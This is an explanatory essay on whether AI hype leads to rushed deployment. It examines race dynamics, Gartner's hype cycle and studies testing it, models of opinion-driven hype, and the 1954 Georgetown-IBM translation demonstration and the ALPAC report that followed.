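# Hype cycles in technology and whether hype about AI leads to rushed deployment

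## Hype, rushed deployment and the argument that links them

Hype usually means public excitement that exceeds what a technology can do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has attracted it in waves since the 1950s, and some of those waves ended in an "AI winter", a period of years when funders and the public lost interest. The consultancy Gartner draws the general pattern as a curve, the hype cycle, on which expectations rise to a peak, fall into a trough and climb back to a plateau. Much of the worry about hype concerns wasted money. Many critics of the AI industry, and some people who work in it, also claim that hype makes AI less safe by pushing developers to release systems before anyone has checked them properly. The claim is plausible, but a hurried release can have other causes, so judging the claim depends a good deal on how one defines "hype" and "rushed deployment".

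### What the terms mean

*Hype* means expectations of a technology that exceed what the evidence at the time supports. A chief executive hypes the firm's software for reading chest X-rays by telling investors that it will replace radiologists within two years, when the firm has tried it only on scans from a single hospital. *Deployment* means putting a system to use where it can affect people outside the team that built it. A hospital deploys the X-ray software when it starts using it to sort real patients. A *safety step* is a test, review, safeguard or staged release meant to find or limit harm before wide use, such as a trial on scans from ten other hospitals. A *rushed deployment* is one in which somebody skipped, shortened or overruled a safety step to save time, although the developer or its peers considered the step necessary. The X-ray software's deployment would be rushed if the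 firm's engineers asked for the ten-hospital trial and a manager cancelled it so that the product could launch at a trade fair.

This last definition deliberately excludes a firm that never thought of the trial, because such a firm was careless or ignorant but did not rush.

The words "at the time" in the definition of hype matter too, because a claim should be judged by the evidence available when it was made, whether or not it later comes true. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, introduced an interview with three hype researchers by playing a clip of Elon Musk, who thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, or the year after at the latest. Hendrix offered this as an example of AI hype. It may be one, but even an extravagant prediction is hype only if it went beyond what test results and rates of progress supported when Musk spoke.

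### Other reasons to hurry

Accurate expectations can rush a release as much as inflated ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race in which every party places enormous value on being first to build a system far more capable than any human. Such a race would probably leave less time for the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) and draw time and money away from safety research. This can happen even when every party is right about the technology. If anything, the pressure is greater then, because the system they are racing to build is achievable.

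Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects from releasing later than a rival, and it too can operate without hype. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants to play a simple race. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The researchers had registered predictions that a higher ceiling would make people more careful and that a player's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe play, but the data supported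 neither.

Across 338 participants, the opponent's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply nearly doubled in the fullest versions of the analysis, with the other factors at their baseline. Players who had fallen behind also leaned towards Unsafe, though this result reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions. These findings are exploratory and come from analyses done after the planned tests had failed. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a bad AI release usually hurts somebody else. And since everyone in the experiment had a rival, it cannot show what the same people would have done without one. But people often chose Unsafe even though the rules fixed the payoffs and nobody had talked up the prize.

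People can also be mistaken about the race itself. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes a situation in which the incentives really reward whoever goes fastest from one in which people just happen to be going fast. "We have to win" is an excuse for imposing heavy burdens on others, or for giving up on coordination, only in the first situation. An essay in Lawfare questions whether the economic incentives are really like that, because AI products mostly lack network effects (the gain each user gets when other users join), so an early lead may not last. A developer could then feel intense competitive pressure over a prize much smaller than it imagines. This would be an inflated expectation about the race, which seems worth distinguishing from one about the technology.

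### The chain from large claims to harm

According to the argument that hype leads to rushed deployment, large claims attract money and competitors to a field. Investors, managers and customers then set deadlines. Each week of testing makes those deadlines harder to meet, so someone cuts a safety step to save time, which makes harm more likely.

The first link in the argument has good historical support. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, ranks the current AI build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history and compares it with the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. The paper models firms in a market where the winner takes most of the revenue, and finds that they invest more than the returns to society justify.

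The way funding creates deadlines is less familiar. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, take up an idea from Harro van Lente, a scholar of science and technology. A general promise attracts funders, who translate it into specific requirements and then measure progress against milestones. They can tolerate some delay, but a developer that keeps missing milestones risks losing their support. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist whom Hendrix interviewed, said investors fear missing out in a winner-takes-all market. In her account, a company wants to get there fastest and hypes its product to do so. The rush can therefore also cause the hype.

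In the middle step of the argument, someone at the developer has to decide whether to keep testing. Another month of tests is worthwhile if the harm it would probably prevent outweighs what the developer would lose by waiting. Hype can shift this comparison toward release in two ways. It increases the loss from delay, since more money and reputation depend on the release date, and it lowers the estimate of harm if the people deciding have come to believe their own claims. People who make the argument tend to leave out an opposite effect. Someone who expects a system to be extremely powerful may also expect it to be dangerous, and ask for more testing.

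According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond quickly with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. If every company does this, they all do less safety work than they would have liked, and their positions in the race stay the same. The formal version of this reasoning is a race model, in which rivals trade care against the chance of finishing first. This is a convincing description of incentives, but only a record of particular releases can show how often companies behave this way.

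Even proof that a company cut a test does not establish that the cut caused the harm, because the test might not have found the fault. The steps in between can also fail. A rich company can absorb a delay, a regulator can make the test compulsory, and a large customer can refuse to buy without it. To take invented numbers, if each of the five steps held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of cases. Someone can therefore believe that each step is likely without believing that the conclusion is likely.

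### Buyers who trust too much

Hype can also cause harm without rushing the developer. A hospital that believes the X-ray firm's claims may see no reason to test the software on its own patients before relying on it.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors made the best-known case for taking this seriously in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They complained that scholars, journalists and policymakers argue about whether an AI system is ethical without first asking whether it works. They used case studies to build a taxonomy of failures. Some systems attempt impossible tasks, some are badly engineered, and some break after deployment. The taxonomy also includes communication failures, in which the seller falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what the product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces this taxonomy and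 connects many of the failures to misjudgements of what a model can do and the misinformed deployments that follow. It also notes that representative tests for general-purpose AI are hard to design, which means that even an honest seller may not know the limits of its own product.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor aim *AI Snake Oil* (2024) mainly at predictive AI, software that forecasts things like whether a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will do well in a job. They argue that such products often cannot do what vendors advertise, and that overstretched institutions buy them anyway for the promise of cheap decisions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is itself a marketing term that encourages people to see understanding where there is none and helps companies replace human services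 with cheaper substitutes. Mulvihill (2026), reviewing the book's chapter on what comes after hype in *CBR*, highlights their warning that the residue of hype will be "sticky", settling into classrooms, workplaces and governance well before any reckoning. Bender and Hanna also hold that current systems are best understood as text and media generators, a view that has become harder to defend as the systems have improved. Their point about buyers does not depend on that view, because a capable system can still be the wrong one for the job.

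Strictly speaking, a buyer who skips a check out of misplaced trust has not rushed. The harm may look the same, but the remedy is different. An independent test of the product might have helped, while giving the developer more time would not have.

### Talk of a race

Other writers worry less about what companies claim for their products than about the narrative of an AI race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), among the earliest, treated this narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they warned that either could encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), written for a foreign-policy audience, argued that the real danger for each country was a rush by everyone to deploy unsafe systems because they perceived a race, rather than falling behind.

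Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which disputes that the United States and China are racing each other to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work. That year he and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were concentrating on getting existing AI adopted across the economy. They wrote that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using fear of a Chinese AGI to justify it. If they are right, those companies do face competitive pressure, but it is usually misdescribed as a race between the United States and China.

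The race story can also remove a safety step through politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, recounts the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was. The episode is therefore good evidence that people used the race story to oppose mandatory testing, but weaker evidence that the story helped defeat the bill.

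### Objections

Pollock and Williams object to treating hype as a defect. Nobody can verify early claims about a radically new technology, because too little time has passed to collect evidence, users have yet to learn what it is good for, and some products only become useful at scale. Nothing gets built unless someone believes in it before the evidence exists. On their account, hype gives a young field legitimacy and direction and lets investors, developers and customers coordinate. They accept that it can mislead people and feed bubbles, but would rather study its effects case by case than presume it deceptive. However, their fieldwork concerns industry analysts and the technology vendors who court them, a setting in which a broken promise mostly costs somebody money. Hype might well help finance a technology and still be a bad guide to when it is ready for patients or passengers.

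OpenAI defends early release on safety grounds. Under its policy of "iterative deployment", it releases gradually stronger systems and learns from how people use and abuse each one. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had worried beforehand about disinformation campaigns and then found that the real abuses included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. Laboratory tests would not easily have revealed these abuses. The argument is strong when the early release is small, the harm is reversible and the developer acts on what it learns, because such a release is itself a safety step. It is much weaker as a reason to skip tests that the developer could have run beforehand, but the term "iterative deployment" can cover both cases.

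Critics can inflate a technology too. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into threats. A writer who warns that an app can control minds, for example, has accepted the company's advertising claims about it. Jascha Bareis, another of the researchers Hendrix interviewed, admits that his own field has the same difficulty, since attacking a sensational claim also draws attention to it. Critics can also exaggerate the effects of hype itself by treating every accident with an overpraised product as proof of the harm hype does.

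### Five questions to ask of each case

Avoiding that mistake requires looking at particular releases, including those that developers tested properly despite high expectations, since these count against the argument. Five questions cover most of what needs checking.

1. What did people expect of the system, and what evidence did they have at the time?
2. Who pressed for speed? It might be investors, managers, customers or a government, and sometimes it is the engineers.
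3. Which safety step did the developer drop, and had anyone involved considered it necessary?
4. What harm followed, and would the missing step have prevented it?
5. What else could explain the decision? Plain rivalry, tight budgets, weak rules and ordinary incompetence all lead people to skip tests. If the same people would have skipped the same test with sober expectations, hype was not the cause.

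## Gartner's hype cycle and the tests of it

Gartner's analysts place technologies along the hype cycle curve, update the chart every year and sell it to companies that are deciding what to buy. A reliable chart would help in judging whether hype leads to rushed deployment. Researchers could check whether developers of technologies at the peak in a given year dropped more safety steps than other developers did. But the chart would be reliable only if technologies followed the curve fairly often and analysts were good at telling how far along it each one was. The evidence on both points is rather weak.

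### Where the curve came from

Jackie Fenn drew the curve in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner. She told Pollock and Williams, who interviewed her for *After Hype*, that hype had until then looked like noise, but she thought she saw a pattern in it. Emerging technologies seemed to her to go through the same burst of excitement and the same letdown, so she sketched a line and marked some examples on it. For the names of the stages she drew on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's religious allegory, whose hero struggles through the Slough of Despond on his way to the Celestial City. She also had in mind economists' theories of long waves of boom and bust, but those waves keep rising and falling, whereas her line recovers and then levels off. Later evidence supports this final recovery and levelling off less than any other part of the curve.

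Fenn had meant the chart as a one-off research note, but clients kept asking her at conferences when she would update it, and other Gartner analysts began drawing it for their own fields. In 1999 a colleague used it in an analysis of e-business to predict the dotcom crash. Fenn calls this "a really nice validation", and it probably did more than anything else to make the chart famous. But it was a single prediction about a very large bubble, and a crash can only confirm the part of the curve where expectations fall.

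Fenn may not have been the first to draw such a graph. The blogger David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain, says she adapted both the graph and the name for her 1995 report from an article that Howard Fosdick published in *Enterprise Systems Journal* in 1992. Pollock and Williams, however, name only Bunyan and the economists as her main inspirations. Fosdick's graph showed publicity for a technology peaking well before the technology became useful to a company's IT department, and he called the early period the "hype phase". He made a weaker claim than Gartner later did. He wanted to help readers tell technologies that would fail from those that had a chance, and he did not assume that a technology would succeed once the publicity died down.

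### Two curves added together

The hype cycle has five phases, which the chest X-ray software can illustrate. The *technology trigger* is its first publication, which draws press attention, often before anyone has a product to sell. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, a few hospitals report good results, and investors, vendors and others expect far more of the software than it can do. In the *trough of disillusionment*, early buyers complain of poor performance and low returns, and some vendors close. On the *slope of enlightenment*, the hospitals that persisted work out what the software is good for, and vendors release second and third versions. By the *plateau of productivity*, the benefits are clear enough for ordinary hospitals to buy it. Gartner says that an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through all five phases, and that some "fall off along the way".

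In a 2008 book, Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino explained the hype cycle's curve as a combination of two others. One is a bell curve of excitement, h(t), which rises and then falls. The other is an S-curve of performance, m(t), which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The height of the hype cycle at time t is roughly h(t) + m(t).

An example with invented numbers shows how adding excitement and performance produces the hype cycle's shape. At the peak, excitement might be 80 and performance 10, for a total of 90. Two years later, excitement has fallen to 5 and performance has risen only to 20, so the total is 25. Performance then climbs to 60, and the total rises too.

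The five-phase shape depends on the numbers chosen. The total would never have dipped if performance had improved quickly enough, and it would have fallen and stayed down if performance had stuck at 20. Both outcomes are ordinary for a technology, and the addition gives no reason to think them less likely than the five phases.

Adding excitement to performance is also odd because the two have no common unit. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, complain that the vertical axis is ambiguous, since it sometimes stands for expectations and sometimes for visibility, which is closer to how much people are talking about a technology. Similarly, a commenter under Gerard's post noticed that the line mostly tracks publicity to the left of the trough and mostly tracks results to the right. Only the excitement part of the sum corresponds to hype, and the chart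 does not show that part separately.

### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts place innovations on the chart without using a formula. They use some numbers, such as financial forecasts of how widely an innovation will spread, but they also listen to briefings from vendors, talk to clients about what they are adopting, and read the press. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that the process included "looking at Google Trends", Google's record of how often people search for a term, and described the final decision as a "judgment call".

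Each technology appears on the chart as a dot, with one analyst responsible for it. An analyst might be responsible for four or five of a chart's 25 dots and have to argue with colleagues over where to place them. One analyst estimated that 50 or 60 analysts are "debating and infighting" over a typical chart, and said that as many as 400 people might play some role in a large one. Colleagues demand evidence for a placement, although an analyst admitted that such evidence is "difficult to find".

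This haggling is a safeguard against an analyst who has become too enthusiastic about a product, which Gartner's people admit happens. One said it was human nature to think the things you study are more advanced than they are, and that less experienced colleagues feel they ought to move their dots forward every year whether or not adoption has grown. An argument between analysts can catch that kind of mistake, but it is less likely to catch one they all share because they have heard the same vendors and read the same articles.

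Two of Gartner's rules also affect how technologies appear to move across its charts. "We never go backwards", an analyst explained, because moving a dot back would mean admitting an error. An analyst who has advanced a technology too soon leaves it in place until the market catches up. Gartner also introduced a three-year limit on how long a technology can stay on a chart, to make room for new ones. If the full cycle takes three to five years, many technologies will leave the chart before they could have completed it. Dots on successive charts therefore almost always move forward and often disappear partway, and they would do so even if the technologies themselves developed quite differently.

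Gartner's hype cycle seems to have given no early warning of the smartphone, one of the most successful products of the period. Pollock and Williams report an analyst's recollection that Gartner dismissed the smartphone early on and left it off the chart. Gerard says that it did appear, in 2006, but already on the slope of enlightenment, with no sign that it had been through a peak. Gartner now tells new analysts to "remember the smartphone".

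### What Gartner advises buyers to do

According to Gartner, clients use the chart to learn about the promise of a technology within their own industry. Their next step should depend on their appetite for risk, which analysts classify as Type A (aggressive), Type B (moderate) or Type C (conservative). Fenn found that companies could immediately identify their own type, and sometimes said that their product department was a Type A while their IT department was a B or a C.

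Aggressive adopters (Type A) can buy early in the hope of an advantage over competitors. Conservative ones (Type C) should wait unless the potential benefit justifies the extra risk. The advice for the middle group (Type B) seems to vary with the analyst. One told Pollock and Williams that a Type B should invest shortly before the peak. Another would tell both Types B and C to avoid anything early on the curve, unless it was "absolutely transformational" and they would lose out by not adopting it. One analyst gave the example of software-as-a-service (programs that customers rent over the internet). When it was past its peak and sliding toward the trough, he would tell Type A adopters to go ahead if they knew what to watch for, and tell the others to wait.

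Fenn first intended the chart as a warning to buyers. She worried that big waves of hype lead organisations "to move in before all the lessons have been learnt", which is very close to the argument that hype leads to rushed deployment. But she also warns against waiting, because in her view serious threats to a company's survival usually come from moving too late. A manager can therefore read the chart as a reason to slow down because everyone is excited, or to hurry because competitors may already be adopting the technology.

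These categories measure the buyer's own risk of wasting money or falling behind competitors. A hospital that describes itself as aggressive, or Type A, may be willing to risk its budget on X-ray software that turns out to be poor. Its patients bear a different risk, and nobody has asked them how much of it they would accept.

### Testing the curve

Tests of the hype cycle need to address two claims. The first is that Gartner's method places technologies correctly on the curve. The second is that technologies tend to follow the curve at all, which could be true even if Gartner misplaces them.

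Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, mostly tested Gartner's method. They collected its energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009 and examined how analysts had treated the 46 technologies on them. For three of these, tidal power, solar panels and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it, they compared Gartner's placements with the number of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model to quantify its analysis. Three technologies from one sector are a small sample. News counts are also a crude measure of expectations, because an article about the failure of tidal power counts as much as one about its promise. The study therefore undermines Gartner's procedure more than the idea that hype rises and falls.

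*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examines the shape of the curve through case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones needed). It found that the patterns "vary a lot". How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted, which might mean expectations about one company's product and about the field as a whole. The researchers chose technologies already well known to have been through a hype, so the study cannot show how common hypes are. But if even well-known hypes differ this much, a single curve is a poor guide to how steep the next fall will be or how long it will last.

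Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for signs that technologies had passed through the cycle and found "incongruences" with the firm's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the older models of a technology's life cycle, and keeping the notion of hype without necessarily keeping the hype cycle. Steinert also worked on the 2010 study, so the two studies' conclusions are not fully independent, although their data differ.

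Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist with twenty years' experience of marketing technology, reviewed each of Gartner's hype cycle charts from 2000 onward. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he reported that few technologies travelled through a recognisable hype cycle, and that Gartner had failed to identify most of the important technologies early in their adoption. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a summary on a networking engineer's blog, Mullany also concluded that many technologies simply die, others progress unnoticed, and some problems take far longer to solve than anyone expected.

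In a passage that Gerard quotes, Mullany wrote that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He wrote that people think it does because they remember their past predictions as better than they were, and recall the technologies that survived more easily than the ones that disappeared. This seems plausible, though Mullany was one reader judging the charts by eye. Gartner may have dropped some of the technologies he counted as disappearing to make room on the page, not because they had died out.

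*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others came into wide use without that swing from excitement to despondency. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered.

If these two estimates cover the same set of technologies, the fifth that completed the cycle would be the four in ten that climbed out after falling into the trough, so about half of all the technologies fell into it. A large disappointment is therefore common, but a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover. Gerard has seen bitcoin advocates use the hype cycle to argue the opposite, that a slump is a routine dip before inevitable success. He points out that at the bottom of the trough, nobody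 has evidence that a recovery is coming.

Some studies are more favourable to Gartner. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites earlier work in which the mood of social media users roughly followed the hype cycle, although the length and intensity of each stage varied considerably between technologies. Shi and Herniman describe a Dutch study in which Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels from 2000 to 2008. All three biofuel technologies it covered showed signs of a hype cycle.

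These findings are compatible with The Economist's figure of a fifth, because the results depend heavily on what counts as following the curve. Public attention to anything goes up and down, so a researcher who accepts a vague resemblance will find far more hype cycles than one who requires a collapse followed by widespread adoption. Selection probably matters too, since researchers were drawn to biofuels partly because they were controversial. The favourable studies make it hard to argue that hype cycles never happen, but they don't show that a technology chosen at random is likely to go through one, even though Gartner's chart puts every technology on the same curve.

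### Producing the curve without the technology

Even where expectations do rise, fall and recover, the pattern has more than one possible explanation. Gartner attributes the recovery to improvements in the technology, but several mathematical models produce much the same pattern from how people form and pass on opinions, with such improvements playing little or no part.

The model that is simplest to follow step by step is in *Hype Cycle Dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2018). It represents opinions about a new technology as a pool, and a fuller pool means that investors are keener. Experts add enthusiastic opinions at a rate λ. Other experts take opinions out to read at a faster rate, μ, starting with the oldest. If an opinion has been in the pool for less than a time T, it is still enthusiastic, and the reader puts a fresh copy back. If it has been there longer than T, it has turned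 sceptical, because people have had time to discover the technology's drawbacks, and the reader discards it without replacing it.

At first the pool is small, and the experts reach each opinion before it has time to turn sceptical. Every opinion therefore goes back in, and the pool grows at the rate λ. The wait lengthens as the pool grows, and once the pool holds more than μT opinions, each new arrival will have to wait longer than T. The pool keeps growing until those opinions reach the front of the queue. The experts then discard them all, one after another, and the pool shrinks at the rate μ − λ. The drop from peak to trough is μT.

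If experts add one opinion a day to a pool and read ten, and opinions turn sceptical after 30 days, the pool takes 330 days to grow to 330 opinions but only about 33 days to fall back to 30. This sudden fall comes from the delay between people forming doubts and others hearing them, and nobody in the model learns anything new about the technology on the day the crash begins.

Hashemi and colleagues also asked how soon an investor could detect that the peak had passed. Expectations fluctuate randomly from day to day, so an alarm sensitive enough to go off early will also give false alarms, and investors who want fewer of those have to accept later warnings. Gartner's analysts face the same tradeoff with much messier information, so they can hardly locate the peak more precisely than an observer who already knows the model's equations.

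The model does not explain the recovery. If it kept running after the trough, the pool would fill again toward an identical peak, and the researchers consider only a single cycle. They say the height of the final plateau depends on the quality of the technology and the size of its market, neither of which they model. *The Rise and Fall of Ideas' Popularity* (2024), which is about ideas in general, leaves out even more. It models interest in an idea as the product of people influencing one another at random, with no outside truth to correct them, and still produces cycles.

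In *Mirage of maturity*, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) use a model to argue that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype cycle of expectations, including the recovery that Gartner calls the slope of enlightenment, even if the technology has not matured or spread to more users. This would be a bigger problem for Gartner than a model that did not generate the recovery, because an observer who saw only the expectations could not tell this curve from the one in Gartner's account.

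If they are right, a recovery in expectations is poor evidence that a technology is ready. If press coverage of the X-ray software collapsed and then became positive again two years later, the software might have improved, or a new group of hospital managers, who missed the first disappointment, might be copying one another's enthusiasm. Someone who initially put the probability of improvement at a half should not change that estimate if a recovery is equally likely either way. If a recovery is twice as likely when the software has improved, the estimate should rise only to two thirds. A trial on scans from ten hospitals would be much better evidence than two more years of press coverage.

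Other models are consistent with the conventional explanation. *Modeling Hype*, an abstract from a system dynamics conference, links expectations and media attention to the growth of a technology's actual capability. In its early simulations, expectations overshoot, adoption slows when performance disappoints, and the recovery comes as capability improves. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) derives similar curves for technologies that grow mainly out of scientific research, and finds that they roughly match the published literature on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens.

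So one curve can come from at least two quite different processes. None of these models can be used to estimate how often each occurs, because a simulation shows only what could happen. Finding out would require measuring expectations and performance for the same technologies over the same years. Until that is done, a recovery on the chart should carry little weight in deciding whether a system is safe to use.

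### Fenn's defence and the chart's influence

Fenn denies that she invented the pattern. She calls the chart "a mirror held up to reality" and says that booms and busts go back as far as recorded history, from tulips to railways. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks consultants made up hype. But her examples support the rise and fall much better than the recovery. Railways became an ordinary and useful technology after their investors had lost a great deal of money, but tulips had no such recovery.

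A more modest defence would be that the chart helps buyers even if most technologies stray from it. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that its main purpose is to remind people that early investments are risky. One said it was "all about dispelling the enthusiasm that is not justified". If about half of breakthrough technologies do slump after a period of excitement, it is reasonable to advise managers to be careful during the excitement. But the same figures don't justify buying during the slump in the expectation of the recovery that comes next on the chart.

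Many people also act on the chart, so it probably does more than reflect the market. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that vendors sometimes "change what they're doing to adapt" to it, which can include speeding up development or cutting investment. Another had worked with big American banks that decided how to spend their innovation budgets partly by looking at the charts for their industry. When Gartner abruptly dropped "big data" from one chart, people in that business were dismayed, and commentators publicly wondered whether the technology had stalled. Analysts themselves seem to think this influence is too obvious to argue about.

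Most of this evidence comes from people at Gartner, who have some reason to believe that their work matters. Pollock and Williams acknowledge that they have not studied in depth how the companies that buy technology use the chart. Still, the accounts are specific, and some reflect badly on the firm. One analyst remembered clients complaining that he had said a technology would move at a certain speed. They had bought it early, but it had made little progress and they had never managed to put it into use.

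That is probably the closest these interviews come to describing a decision hurried by hype, and it ended in wasted money. A vendor that speeds up its work because its dot on the chart has moved might well skip a test, but none of the interviews describes a vendor doing so. The chart's influence also makes the curve harder to test. If investors avoid badly placed technologies and back well-placed ones, a technology may follow the curve partly because of where Gartner placed it.

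### What a placement says about AI

AI now features in several of Gartner's charts. Gartner (2025) organised that year's chart of emerging technologies around the four themes of autonomous business, "hypermachinity", augmented humanity and techno-societal fragility. In the last theme, Gartner acknowledges that technology can make a society more brittle. But the themes only group technologies that business leaders should watch, and they do not replace testing the products.

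On its separate chart for AI, Gartner has broken its own rule that technologies never move backwards. Pollock and Williams found that in 2023 it advanced edge AI, which runs on local devices rather than in a data centre, and AI services that customers rent through the cloud. In 2024 it moved both back, which caused some confusion in the market. Gartner presented such changes as refinements, and they are reasonable if its analysts had learned something. But a buyer who acted on the 2023 chart had relied on a judgement that Gartner withdrew a year later.

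Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are hard to place on such a chart because each label covers very different systems. A single dot for AI agents would represent both a program that books meetings and one that can change the records on a hospital's computers. The two may attract equal excitement, but the second can do far more damage.

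If Gartner puts agents at the peak, its analysts think expectations have run ahead of results. That is a good reason to ask a vendor for test results and to find out who is pressing for a launch date. The placement does not show whether the analysts are right, or whether any particular developer has skipped a safety step. People often describe the AI winters as troughs, but they do so with hindsight, which a reader of this year's chart lacks. Whether expectations of AI in 2026 are inflated depends on how the claims compare with what the systems can do, and a position on the curve summarizes that comparison poorly.

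A technology in the trough is not necessarily safer. Its buyers are disappointed, usually with the return on their money, but it may still be capable enough to hurt somebody. A vendor under less pressure to launch might test for longer, while one running out of cash might stop testing. Even reaching the plateau shows only that many people have found a technology worth using. Cars, for example, had been in mass use for decades before governments made seat belts compulsory.

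## The first AI boom and its end, 1954 to 1980

In the 1950s and 1960s, a few prominent researchers predicted that computers would soon translate Russian, learn from experience and do any job a person could. None of this happened on schedule, and between 1966 and 1974 several government agencies cut the field's funding. Many accounts call the years that followed the first "AI winter", a phrase researchers coined only in 1984, though at least one historian denies that this winter happened. The boom is an odd case for studying whether hype leads to rushed deployment, because some of the predictions were extravagant but hardly anyone outside machine translation had a system to deploy.

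### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes how IBM and linguists at Georgetown University prepared the event. The system had a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules of grammar. IBM claimed "more than sixty" sentences in its press release, but Paul Garvin, the linguist who worked out the rules, later listed 49. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content."

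The rules depended on codes the team had attached to particular words. In Russian, "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the program had to reverse the order. *Gyeneral* carried the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. When the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. The team therefore had to foresee each difficulty and label the words in advance, which was manageable for 250 items and a few dozen chosen sentences.

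Newspapers announced that a "robot brain" had translated Russian into the King's English. Plumb (1954) wrote in the New York Times article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages within five years, perhaps three. He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Each rule would then have to cover 200 words, compared with about 42 vocabulary items in the demonstration, even though a larger vocabulary includes more words with several meanings.

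That was hype, since six rules and some hand-picked sentences could not support the claim. Dostert was more careful than the press. He compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk, and warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. IBM also said in its press release, though few reporters repeated it, that translating even a small part of a language took two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight.

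The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for a decade of research on machine translation. In 1964 they set up a committee, ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them on it. *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), the committee's report, put the spending at about $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the $20 million included computer equipment, unrelated linguistics and the committee's own costs. Even the lower figure was about what the government spent on all its translation in a year.

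ALPAC defined machine translation as a process without human editing, and concluded that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text or was about to. The committee printed samples from four then-current systems next to sentences from 1954 and observed that the older ones were easier to read. Hutchins considers this comparison a major flaw. Two of the four systems were still prototypes, and all four were translating text they had not been prepared for, whereas IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 system for the specific sentences it translated. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, but it also shows that people could have learned little from the 1954 demonstration about how well machines would translate ordinary text.

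ALPAC's second reason for its verdict, unrelated to broken promises, was that the government did not need the machines. Its Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. Even a good program would have competed with a large surplus of cheap labour. The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for it.

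According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. He adds that its effect is easy to exaggerate, since Georgetown's project had received no money after 1963 and the University of Texas continued its work until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on the problem and that enthusiasm had faded.

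### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn from examples instead of following a linguist's rules. He developed his perceptron, an early neural network, in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy, and predicted that it "may eventually be able to learn, make decisions, and translate languages".

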